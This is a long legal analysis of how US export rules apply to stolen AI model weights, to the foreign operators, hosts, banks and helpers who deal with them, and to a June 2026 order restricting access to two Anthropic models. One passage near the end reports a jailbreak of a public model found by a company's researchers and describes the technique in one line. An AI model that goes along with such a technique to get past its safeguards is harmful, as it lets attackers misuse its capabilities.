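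Encryption can change the date of the export. The EAR's exclusion for end-to-end encrypted files applies only if the encryption is as good as a named federal standard and no third party gets the means to decrypt the file. BIS wrote these conditions for companies and might deny that a thief can use the exclusion. If a thief can, the release happens when someone abroad decrypts the file. A copy that left the United States on November 10, 2026, and was first decrypted by the buyer on November 25 would fall under the rules in force on November 25, and the law changes between those dates.

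### "To the same extent"

The hacker needs authorization only where an ordinary exporter would need it for the same release to the same person. If the laboratory could have emailed its weights to the operator without a license, the hacker did not violate the EAR by stealing them for the operator.

Under the export rules, stealing goods does not in itself create a license requirement. Someone who steals a truckload of office chairs in Ohio and ships them to Kuala Lumpur has committed several crimes, but the shipment needs no export license because the chairs are EAR99 and Malaysia is under no embargo.

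BIS's stated purpose in writing the paragraph was to settle whether the victim or the thief is responsible for a release. Although BIS had hackers in mind, nothing in the preamble suggests that it meant to require licenses for items that otherwise need none. Whether the theft was a violation therefore depends on how the list treated weights on the day of the theft.

### The entry for weights

Before 2025 the Commerce Control List had no entry specifically for AI weights, so general-purpose weights were EAR99, whether they counted as technology or as software.

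The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) changed this in January 2025 by creating ECCN 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 58 days to reach that number. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, later training such as fine-tuning counted toward the total. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of later training therefore exceeded the threshold.

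Exports of these weights needed a license for every country, and BIS said it would presume denial for most of them. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, alongside strict security conditions for weights stored abroad. Thieves would have been very unlikely to qualify for the exception.

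The entry also excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one. BIS measured power by the number of training operations. Mondaq reports that when BIS issued the rule, BIS did not believe any existing model met the entry's terms.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS did not require compliance until May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it while its formal rescission was pending.

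That took another eighteen months. In the meantime, someone asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules before they take effect. Commerce replied that it had only begun rescinding the framework, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO decided in May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and should have gone to Congress. It also found that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect".

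GAO's finding is persuasive because Commerce had conceded the main fact, although GAO does not try export cases and its decision did not require BIS to enforce anything. An agency can decline to enforce a regulation without repealing it, and anyone who ignores the regulation before it is repealed still violates it.

BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026, when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports. BIS noted that nobody had ever enforced the rule. Repealing a regulation does not normally excuse earlier violations of it, so a theft in February 2026, for example, could still have been unlawful under the EAR, though a prosecution seems very unlikely.

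The entry may have covered very few models anyway. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If intruders had stolen one of these models while the entry was in force, they would have taken EAR99 weights.

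This is a serious objection to the threshold. BIS wanted to control the most capable closed models and used training operations as a proxy for capability. The proxy stopped working once better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made the same point about safety regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that laws on large AI developers start at 10^25 operations.

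### Date and recipient

The table applies these rules to a stolen file of general-purpose weights that no other list entry describes. The middle row assumes a closed model that met the terms of 4E091. For a closed model that did not, the results are the same as in the other two rows.

| When the weights left the United States | Ordinary company, country under no embargo | Company on the Entity List | Military-intelligence user in a country the rule covers | Country under a comprehensive embargo |
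|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 13, 2025 | No license needed | License needed if the company's listing covers all items subject to the EAR, as most do | License needed if the sender knows who the user is | License generally needed |
| January 13, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | License needed on paper; compliance due from May 15, 2025, and BIS did not enforce the requirement | License needed because of the entry, and usually the listing as well | License needed because of the entry, even without knowledge of the user | License needed because of the entry, and generally the embargo as well |
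| From November 19, 2026 | No license needed | As before January 13, 2025 | As before January 13, 2025 | As before January 13, 2025 |

In the worked case, the operator is an ordinary company in a country under no embargo. If the intruders copy the weights out in December 2026, the export needs no license, and neither the intruders nor the operator violates the EAR through that export. This holds even if the host country is Malaysia or one of the other four countries for which BIS added a license requirement in November. That requirement covers advanced chips and related software and technology, and nothing in it suggests that BIS meant to include every model that runs on a chip.

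It also holds if the recipient is an ordinary company in China, which is not under a comprehensive embargo. Once stolen, a closed American model that its developer would never send to China is easier to send there lawfully than many machine tools are.

A few added facts would change the result, and the most likely one concerns the intruders. Section 734.15(b) covers a release "to yourself", so a group that works from North Korea and downloads the weights to its own machines needs authorization for that export, even if it then sells the file to an ordinary company in Malaysia.

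The intruders might also work for a foreign army's intelligence service. The license requirement for military-intelligence users applies to EAR99 items, but only if the sender knows about the user or the use. Section 734.15(b) removes the need for knowledge only in deciding whether a release occurred, so the license requirement's own knowledge condition still applies. Hackers who take the weights for their own service meet that condition, but a criminal group that sells the file to a front company may not. The rule may not cover a civilian spy agency.

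The operator might also be on the Entity List, in which case the license requirement applies whether or not the sender knows of the listing. In May 2025 BIS warned that a foreign company could be added to the list for training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An operator that fine-tunes models for Chinese customers might be a candidate. But a listing would apply only from its date, so it would not make an earlier theft an export violation.

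Whether an operator counts as listed may also depend on who owns it. In 2025 BIS extended the end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies, generally those at least half owned by them, then suspended the change. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the suspension was to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. If the rule is back in force, an unlisted operator that belongs to a listed company counts as listed, and a theft on its behalf requires a license.

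An intruder who copies a whole disk to get the weights may also take unpublished chip designs, or controlled drawings that a customer uploaded. Each file has its own classification, so even if exporting the weights required no license, the theft could still violate the EAR because of other files copied incidentally.

Finally, BIS can privately notify a company, through an is-informed letter, that a particular export now needs a license. If the laboratory had received such a letter, it is unclear whether the intruders would need a license too, because § 734.15(b) refers to the authorization that an export "to that person" would require without specifying whose export. BIS could argue that the intruders needed a license because the laboratory would have needed one. The better view is probably that a private notice binds only those who receive it, since the intruders would otherwise be subject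 to a requirement they could not have discovered.

### Sending a second copy abroad

If the operator later sends the weights to a partner in Brazil, that is a reexport, because the file is still of US origin, and the operator is now the one who must comply. The analysis is the same as for the theft, applied to the new recipient. Sending the file to an ordinary Brazilian company requires no license, but sending it to a listed company or a buyer in Cuba generally does. The operator's own second data center in another country counts as a separate destination, even if no one else ever receives the file. Giving the file to another company in the host country is an in-country transfer, and the Entity List applies to that as well.

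Each copy therefore needs its own analysis. An operator that received the weights without an export violation can still commit one later by sending them to a customer the controls don't permit.

The operator's foreign engineers raise a similar issue, because showing technology to a national of a third country is a deemed reexport. In 2016, BIS made an exception for companies authorized to receive the technology, provided that sending it to the employee's own country would not require a license either. BIS counts a company as authorized if no license was required. On the facts of the worked case, the operator is "authorized" even though it bought stolen weights, so it may show them to an engineer from India or Brazil.

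Operators often alter a model before passing it on. They may train it further or quantize it, which means storing the weights with less precision to make the file smaller. While 4E091 existed, BIS had a direct product rule for weights made abroad. Mondaq reports that the rule covered weights fine-tuned or quantized on certain chips and computers subject to the EAR. Further training could even have brought a model into the entry. If the stolen model had taken 9.5 × 10^25 operations and the operator added 10^25, the total would have been 1.05 × 10^26, and the operator would have needed a license to send the result anywhere. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule removed this direct product rule too.

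Without it, the status of an altered copy depends on whether the copy is still the American item. A quantized copy almost certainly is, just as a smaller photocopy of a drawing is still the drawing. An extensively retrained model might be a new, foreign-made item. In that case the rule on American content would not bring a copy bound for China back under the EAR, because EAR99 weights do not count toward the American share. An operator could therefore argue that a heavily retrained copy is outside the EAR and that it may send the copy even to a listed Chinese company, unless one of the direct product rules for particular listed companies applies.

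How much retraining this would take is unclear, but the old entry offers a rough comparison. It still excluded a closed model built on published weights if the additional training did not exceed 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. BIS evidently thought that a model with a little extra training was, for practical purposes, the same model. An operator that had fine-tuned a stolen model for a few days would have trouble arguing that it had made a new one.

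### When the thieves post the weights

The thieves might put the weights on a public website instead of selling them. If the weights then counted as published, they would no longer be subject to the EAR.

One commenter on the 2016 rule observed that the definition of "published" seemed to let people release unclassified technology from the EAR simply by posting it. Another called internet posting a loophole, because a site might be obscure and BIS had set no minimum time for the material to stay up. BIS made no changes in response and confirmed that publishing unclassified technology releases it from the EAR. Another commenter noted that the definition did not appear to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that "other laws and regulations" address such cases.

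One could read that short reply as leaving stolen material outside the definition, which would keep leaked weights subject to the EAR. It more naturally means that posting counts as publication no matter who does it, and that the law of theft, computer crime or trade secrets deals with the person who did it. The definition depends on whether the public can get the material and does not mention who owns it. BIS also wrote that copyright does not keep material from being published, so the laboratory could not use any copyright it has in the file to argue that the file is unpublished. Still, a court might hesitate to let a thief end the government's jurisdiction by uploading a file, and the sentence in the preamble is weak authority for requiring it to.

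On the natural reading, a listed company, or one in Iran, could download the publicly posted weights without a license under the EAR, although it would have needed one to buy the same file privately from the thieves. Treasury sanctions might still restrict other dealings with such a company. A sale on a members-only forum would not remove the license requirement, because the public could not get the file. If the intruders sent the weights to a listed company in October and posted them publicly in November, the October export would still be a violation.

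While 4E091 existed, a leak could also have released other companies' models from its controls. The entry excluded closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one. If thieves had posted a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and BIS had accepted it as published, the entry would no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer operations.

With the entry gone, posting affects only the leaked model. The operator in the worked case could post the weights to take its own copy out of the EAR and end any duty to screen the people it sends the file to. But it would lose most of its business, since anyone with enough chips could then run the same model and undercut it.

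## When running the stolen copy is a violation

An operator that keeps the weights to itself can run the model for years without moving the file. Nothing crosses a border, and the EAR do not control services "as such". But when BIS stated that principle in 2016, it named two exceptions that matter to the operator and the people who help it. General Prohibition Ten covers anyone who knowingly deals with an item tied to an export violation. Section 744.6 covers Americans who support certain weapons programs or military-intelligence bodies, even if they supply no item.

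### The conditions of General Prohibition Ten

Most export rules concern sending an item, but General Prohibition Ten also covers what people do with it after it arrives. BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* lists "store, use, loan, dispose of, transport, forward, or otherwise service" among the forbidden dealings. Section 764.2(e), in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, repeats the rule in nearly the same words and adds negotiations to facilitate such dealings. No license exception overcomes the prohibition.

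A person who deals with the stolen weights breaks the rule only if four conditions hold:

1. The weights are subject to the EAR.
2. A violation of the export rules has occurred in connection with the weights, is about to occur, or is intended.
3. The person does one of the listed things with the weights, such as using, storing, selling, financing or servicing them.
4. The person knows of the violation.

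Because the weights are American, they are subject to the EAR no matter who deals with them, unless publication or heavy retraining has taken them outside the regulations. Whether a violation has occurred is also the same question for everyone, and the answer decides most cases.

### An export violation, and not only a theft

General Prohibition Ten applies only if someone has violated, or plans to violate, ECRA, the EAR, or an order or license issued under them. Computer intrusion and trade secret theft are crimes under other laws, so they do not count. The prohibition therefore does not apply if copying the weights out of the United States needed no export license and nobody has broken or plans to break another export rule in connection with them.

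In the worked case, intruders copy general-purpose weights in December 2026 for an ordinary company in a country under no embargo. They need no license, so the operator does not violate General Prohibition Ten by running the model, even if it knows every detail of the burglary and paid for it.

Small changes in the file's history reverse the result. Suppose the intruders work from North Korea and download the weights to their own machines before selling them. That download needed a license, so an export violation has occurred. An operator in Malaysia that buys the file and knows about the download may not store or run it, even though Malaysia is not under embargo.

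The date of the theft can matter as much as the thieves' location. If intruders stole a model in October 2026 that met the terms of ECCN 4E091, BIS's removal of the entry in November did not undo the violation. BIS's treatment of Libya supports this reading. The comprehensive US embargo on Libya ended on April 29, 2004, but goods that companies had shipped there illegally were still in use. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* allows people to use or service the less sensitive goods without a license, provided that they tell BIS within 90 days what they know about how the goods reached Libya. Anyone who took part in the illegal shipment is excluded. BIS would hardly have needed these terms if lifting a control automatically cleared goods exported in breach of it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)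 mentions no similar relief for weights in its account of the November rule.

Two operators could therefore run the same model, one from a copy stolen in October and the other from a copy stolen in December, and only the first would be breaking the rule. The first operator would argue that it could not have known of a violation because Commerce had announced that it would not enforce the requirement. GAO's published finding that the rule remained in effect weakens that argument, but BIS would still be punishing the use of a file after choosing not to enforce the requirement on its export.

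General Prohibition Ten can also apply before the violation happens. Suppose the operator agrees to send a copy of the weights next month to a company on the Entity List. From the day of the agreement, it uses the weights knowing that someone intends a violation in connection with them. Read literally, the prohibition then covers every query the operator answers in the meantime, even those unrelated to the planned transfer.

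If the operator unlawfully sends Shanghai a controlled chip procedure that the model wrote, the item in that violation is the procedure. BIS could argue that the violation was also "in connection with" the weights, but that reading is too broad because it would also make it illegal to keep using mail software after sending one unlawful email.

### Which copy carries the violation

BIS wrote the prohibition for things such as machine tools. Stealing a file, unlike stealing a machine, can leave the owner with a copy. If "the item" meant the weights as information, the prohibition would also cover the laboratory's own copy, and the laboratory, knowing about the theft, would break the law by continuing to run its own model. Section 764.2(e) does not expressly rule this out, since it covers items that have been exported and also any item "otherwise subject to the EAR".

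The sensible reading is that the violation attaches to the unlawfully exported copy and any copies made from it. On that reading, the laboratory's original is unaffected, but the operator's file is covered even if it has passed through several brokers, because it derives from the copy the intruders took.

### The operator

Running the model is a use of the weights, because the servers load them from storage and calculate with them to produce each word of an answer. "Use" in General Prohibition Ten presumably has its ordinary meaning. BIS's glossary defines the term more narrowly, as six activities from operation to refurbishing, and few users would perform all six. But according to BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, terms in quotation marks are the ones that appear on the Commerce Control List, and "use" has no quotation marks in General Prohibition Ten. The operator also stores the weights, which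 meets the condition separately. It probably doesn't sell them, because its customers receive only answers.

The operator's better defense is that it lacked the required knowledge. It knows that the file is stolen, but the rule requires knowledge of an export violation, and whether one occurred may depend on where the thieves were. However, willful avoidance of facts counts as evidence of knowledge, so an operator that pays anonymous sellers and deliberately avoids asking who they are would struggle to plead ignorance. The outcome is less clear if the operator knows all the facts but mistakenly believes that the export was lawful.

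An innocent buyer can also learn of the theft later. A company might buy the weights from a broker who claims to have a license from the laboratory, then read in the news a year later that hackers in North Korea stole them. The trade lawyer Thompson explains in *What You Need to Know About EAR General Prohibition 10* that a foreign end user who becomes aware of the original violation may no longer use, sell or otherwise dispose of the item without BIS's permission. The company's earlier use was lawful, but continuing to use the weights without that permission would be a violation.

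### The hosting company

The operator in the worked case has its own data center, but an operator could instead rent one. If it keeps the weights on a cloud company's disks, the cloud company stores them. A landlord that supplies only space, electricity and cooling for the operator's locked cabinets does not store the weights in any ordinary sense, so BIS would have to argue that the landlord "otherwise services" them.

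BIS has read that phrase broadly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia without a license, and warned that refueling, repairing or supplying spare parts for them would fall under the prohibition. Supplying electricity to a server is roughly like refueling a plane, except that the thieves exported the weights, not the server. The landlord services a building that houses the servers that run the weights, and each step makes it harder to say that the landlord services the weights.

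*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) raises the same doubt about BIS's approach to chips. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reports that BIS officials would treat a software update as servicing a restricted chip if the software supports the chip's use. They would also object to supplying a part that someone else will build into a server containing such a chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, since these suppliers arguably do nothing to the chip itself. On BIS's approach, a contractor who tunes the operator's software so that the stolen model runs faster would be servicing the weights. The argument for that conclusion is fairly strong even on a narrower reading, because the software works directly on the weights. The argument that the landlord is servicing the weights is much weaker.

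A hosting company will usually not know what is on its customers' disks, but the laboratory can inform it by sending a letter with evidence of the theft and the export violation. The host then risks a violation either way, because keeping the file is storing the item and deleting it is arguably disposing of it. Under section 764.5(g), anyone may notify BIS of a violation and ask permission to do something that the rule would otherwise forbid. Returning an unlawfully exported item to the United States requires only a notification, but sending back a copy of a file leaves the other copy in place. A prudent host would cut off the operator's access, notify BIS and ask permission to delete the file, which BIS would have little reason to refuse.

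### The bank

The list of forbidden dealings also includes "finance". In October 2024 BIS issued its first guidance to financial institutions on complying with the EAR. Locke Lord's *BIS Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (2024) notes that General Prohibition Ten binds these institutions wherever they are located or headquartered, and Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Department of Commerce Provides More Prescriptive Guidance for Financial Institutions* calls the prohibition "temporally and geographically unbounded". According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, this appears to be the first time BIS formally indicated that it could act directly against banks, American or foreign, for breaking the export rules.

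A bank that lends the operator money to buy the weights, knowing that the file left the United States unlawfully, finances the item. It is doubtful that "finance" also covers a bank that only processes customers' monthly payments, since the customers are paying for answers. One could argue that the bank finances the stolen model "in part" because this income keeps it running, but the same argument would cover a bank that handles the operator's payroll.

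The bank may also never learn enough, because to its compliance staff the operator looks like any other company that sells API access. If an American indictment or a public notice named the operator, the bank would know more, and many banks would then close the account without waiting for a court to decide what "finance" means.

### Whether customers use the weights

It is harder to say whether a customer who sends a query uses the weights. BIS's opinions on cloud services do not settle this, because in them BIS asked whether software had moved to the customer, and General Prohibition Ten covers use without any movement. People ordinarily say they use a model when they type questions into it. BIS's phrase "remote end user", which Holland & Knight quotes from the preamble to the November rule, also suggests that the customer is a user.

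The better view is that the operator uses the weights and the customer uses the operator's service. Most of the other verbs in the list describe people who have the item, move it or acquire a stake in it. A customer cannot load, copy, store or alter the weights, and does not decide whether they run. In *BIS Takes Enforcement Actions Against Three Russian Airlines* (2022), the agency warned about the "operation of, or service to" the listed Russian aircraft. It did not mention passengers, though people would ordinarily say that a passenger uses a plane. This is modest evidence, because an agency may leave passengers alone for practical reasons even if it thinks the words cover them.

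A customer might go beyond prompting the model by renting a private copy, deciding when it runs and having the operator fine-tune it. Such a customer controls the weights much as an airline controls a leased plane, so BIS would have a good argument that the customer uses the weights.

Even if every customer used the weights, few would know of an export violation. An unusually low price might suggest that something is wrong with the service, but not that hackers sent the file through an embargoed country. A large business that received the laboratory's evidence and kept its account open would be at greater legal risk, especially if it had offices in the United States.

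### Knowledge by public notice

According to Lichtenbaum, BIS once applied General Prohibition Ten mostly to companies that had reported their own mistakes. A company that discovered it had shipped an item unlawfully had to stop servicing the item until BIS gave permission. In 2022, BIS used the rule in a new way by publishing a list of specific aircraft. The list notified the whole industry of probable violations, so a repair shop in a third country could no longer claim ignorance. Lichtenbaum compares this to an is-informed letter addressed to everyone.

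BIS went further in May 2025 with *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, which names three advanced chips from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance also covers any other chip of similar power that a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country has developed or produced. BIS warned people and companies "in the United States and abroad" that using such a chip without its authorization could lead to fines, loss of export privileges or imprisonment.

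Ascend chips are probably subject to the EAR under the direct product rules, because designers probably used American software or technology to draw them up, or factories probably made them with equipment derived from such technology. If so, sending the design files to the factory and the finished chips back to the designer or seller probably required a license. A license may also have been necessary because a company on the Entity List took part. BIS has published that there is a high probability these licenses were missing, so anyone who now uses an Ascend chip knows of a probable violation, unless they can show that the licenses exist. BIS advised buyers to confirm with their suppliers that the licenses exist, and exempted people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

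The Ascend guidance is the closest precedent for using an earlier violation to reach people who run AI systems abroad. Someone using an Ascend chip may have bought it openly, in a country under no embargo, from a seller who had no part in making it. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that the guidance's only link to the United States is the asserted direct product rule. Stolen weights have a stronger link because they are American from the start, so BIS would not need to argue that the way they were made brings them under US rules.

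The precedent is weaker on whether there is a violation at all, the question that matters most for the operator. With the Ascend chips, BIS could identify particular manufacturing steps that needed a license. BIS could publish a similar notice naming a stolen model, and that might well give hosting companies and banks the required knowledge, but it could not create the violation. For weights stolen in December 2026 on the facts of the worked case, BIS would have no unlicensed export to identify.

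Commerce also seems to have reconsidered how far to press the claim. Its first announcement said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Japan Times reports that the department later changed the statement to refer to the risks of using them. The guidance itself kept the presumption. As with the weights, it leaves open whether someone who only queries a model running on an Ascend chip has used the chip.

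The guidance would apply directly to an operator with Ascend chips in its data center. The presumed violation would concern the chips, so it would not matter whether the model was stolen, licensed or free to download.

### Americans who help

Section 744.6 forbids "U.S. persons" to support certain activities without a license, whether or not there was a theft or any earlier violation. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* gives the text in force in August 2026. The activities include work on nuclear explosives and missiles in specified countries, and on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. They also include military intelligence in or for Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group of heavily restricted countries. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of these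 activities.

The company that wrote to BIS about cloud computing in October 2008 also asked whether this section applied. BIS replied in January 2009 that it could, because the section covers services even when the EAR do not otherwise control them. The provider had to know that its service would "directly assist" the missile, chemical or biological weapons work that the section then described. BIS has since widened the rule. The service no longer has to assist "directly", only to be one that "may assist or benefit" a listed end use, and BIS has added military intelligence to the list. The rule can therefore cover answering a military-intelligence agency's queries, since even the old wording could cover renting out computers.

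An American engineer who keeps the operator's API running would need a license to continue that work after learning that a large account belongs to a Chinese military-intelligence unit that uses the model to sort intercepted messages. BIS reviews such license applications with a presumption of denial. If the operator's Chinese customers were ordinary businesses, the section would not forbid the engineer's work, even though the model is stolen. The section would also apply to an American engineer at the laboratory that built the model who knowingly provided the same service to the same unit.

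*BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applies this section to AI. Americans may need a license if they know that their work may assist in training models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that those models will serve weapons work or military intelligence. The statement does not mention inference, but this probably makes little difference because the section covers any service, whether it involves building a model or running one.

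Several kinds of helper count as US persons:

- **Staff and contractors.** Citizens and permanent residents remain bound when they live abroad and work for a foreign company, as the training firm ECTI's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons' Activities Under the Biden Administration* points out. A French consultant who gives the operator technical support from Seattle is also bound while in the United States.
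- **Investors and lenders.** The section lists financing among the forbidden services. An American fund that puts new money into the operator, knowing of the military-intelligence account, needs a license. It is less clear that a fund violates the section by merely keeping shares it bought before it knew.
- **American suppliers.** An American company is bound, and so is its foreign branch. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is generally not a US person, but the Americans who work for it are.

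BIS can also remove doubts about knowledge here by informing Americans, individually or through a notice in the Federal Register, that an activity needs a license because it could involve forbidden support. If another department already requires a license for the same activity, as the Treasury often does under its sanctions, that department's rules apply instead of section 744.6.

A wholly foreign operator is not a US person, and hiring one American does not make it one. But Section 764.2(b) forbids any person to cause, aid or induce a violation, so an operator that assigned an American engineer to the military-intelligence account could be liable for the engineer's violation. An operator with no American staff, investors or suppliers avoids this liability.

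### Whether American law can reach the operator

The operator may object that an American regulation should not decide what it may do with a file on its own servers. It is a foreign company with no American parent, and it runs those servers in its own country under that country's laws.

BIS holds that its jurisdiction follows the item. In the provision on Libya, it wrote that General Prohibition Ten binds everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". Congress wrote a nearly identical list of forbidden dealings into ECRA's section on unlawful acts, so the rule also has a basis in statute. The structure of the EAR is consistent with jurisdiction that follows the item. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* covers certain activities of Americans wherever they are, but covers a foreigner's activities only if an order prohibits them. The EAR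 therefore generally do not cover a foreigner's service that involves no American item, but they do cover a foreigner's use of an unlawfully exported American item.

BIS has acted on this view against foreign companies, in part for conduct inside their own country. In April 2022 it issued orders against the Russian airlines Aeroflot, Azur Air and UTair. They had flown planes subject to the EAR into Russia without licenses, then used some of them on domestic routes such as Moscow to Vladivostok. BIS treated those domestic flights as separate violations of General Prohibition Ten. An operator that runs unlawfully exported weights in its own data center is in the same position as an airline that flies an unlawfully reexported plane between two cities at home. The airlines had committed the original violation themselves, whereas the operator may have bought the file from someone else, but the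 prohibition applies regardless of who committed the original violation.

Other governments need not accept the claim. China's commerce ministry called the Ascend guidance an attempt to ban Chinese chips worldwide on a "presumption of violation", and Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025) reports that the ministry threatened legal action against firms that complied. A bank with business in both the United States and China could face penalties from one for obeying the other. A host country might similarly object to an American order to shut down a data center on its territory, or it might willingly help.

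Even when a violation has occurred, the penalties may be hard to enforce. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The operator's executives may be safe at home if their government will not extradite them, but they risk arrest if they travel to the United States or to a country that would. A civil fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

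BIS has more effect on the operator's suppliers. An order denying export privileges can cut a company off from items subject to the EAR, and anyone else who supplies the company in breach of the order violates the rules. The orders against the three airlines ran for 180 days, and BIS could renew them. Such an order would make it harder for an operator to replace failed chips or add new ones. If the order also barred the operator from using any item subject to the EAR, running the model would violate it even if the original theft had needed no license. But BIS needs grounds for such an order, such as a violation of the EAR or of certain other statutes, or an imminent violation that the order would prevent.

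In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". It could therefore list the operator in the worked case, which has broken no export rule by running the model. The listing would not make it unlawful for the operator to keep running its existing copy, because the restrictions apply to sending items to a listed company. If a newer model's weights were stolen after the listing, exporting them to the operator would require a license, and the operator would violate General Prohibition Ten by running that model.

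## The June 2026 order that treated access as an export

For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, although users never received the weights. The department seems to have reasoned that letting someone query a model releases the model to them. If that reasoning is right, the operator reexports the stolen weights each time it answers a customer in another country, and BIS's cloud opinions do not protect it.

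### From the letter to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos is good at finding security holes in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Fable is a version of Mythos with more safeguards, meant for the public. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic gave the government a preview before the release and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

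Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then told officials that its researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

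At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts that now required a license: sending either model out of the United States, transferring it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last of these covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

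American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Two days later, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what risk the department had seen and how it distinguished among advanced models, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*.

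On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for attorneys, asked the federal court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Its developers in Canada had lost access, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claims that the order went beyond both ECRA and the main sanctions statute, as well as the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told reporters that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

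On June 26, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It lifted the license requirement on Mythos for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable, the model built for the public, stayed under the full requirement.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable became available again on July 1. The National Law Review reported later that month that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. Lutnick had already removed the license requirement, so that limit presumably came from Anthropic's policy or its understanding with the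 government.

Legion then voluntarily dropped its suit, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

### What the letters controlled

The June 12 letter could be read as covering only the weights. It listed the ordinary acts in the EAR, and a license requirement for sending a model abroad or releasing it to a foreign employee makes sense if "model" means the file. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers, and it shut down more than it had to.

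The June 26 letter makes that reading hard to maintain. As Reddie quotes it, Lutnick had decided to "permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", and he lifted the license requirement for exports, reexports and transfers to them. The partners were American organizations that would use Mythos, and nothing suggests that Anthropic planned to send them the weights. They would not have needed this relief if querying the model had never required a license. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the concern was "the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reports, although Anthropic had disseminated only access to it.

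Mayer Brown also concludes that Commerce treated API access as a release. The firm says this position is novel, as is the decision to treat the model itself, not only its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

### The two legal grounds

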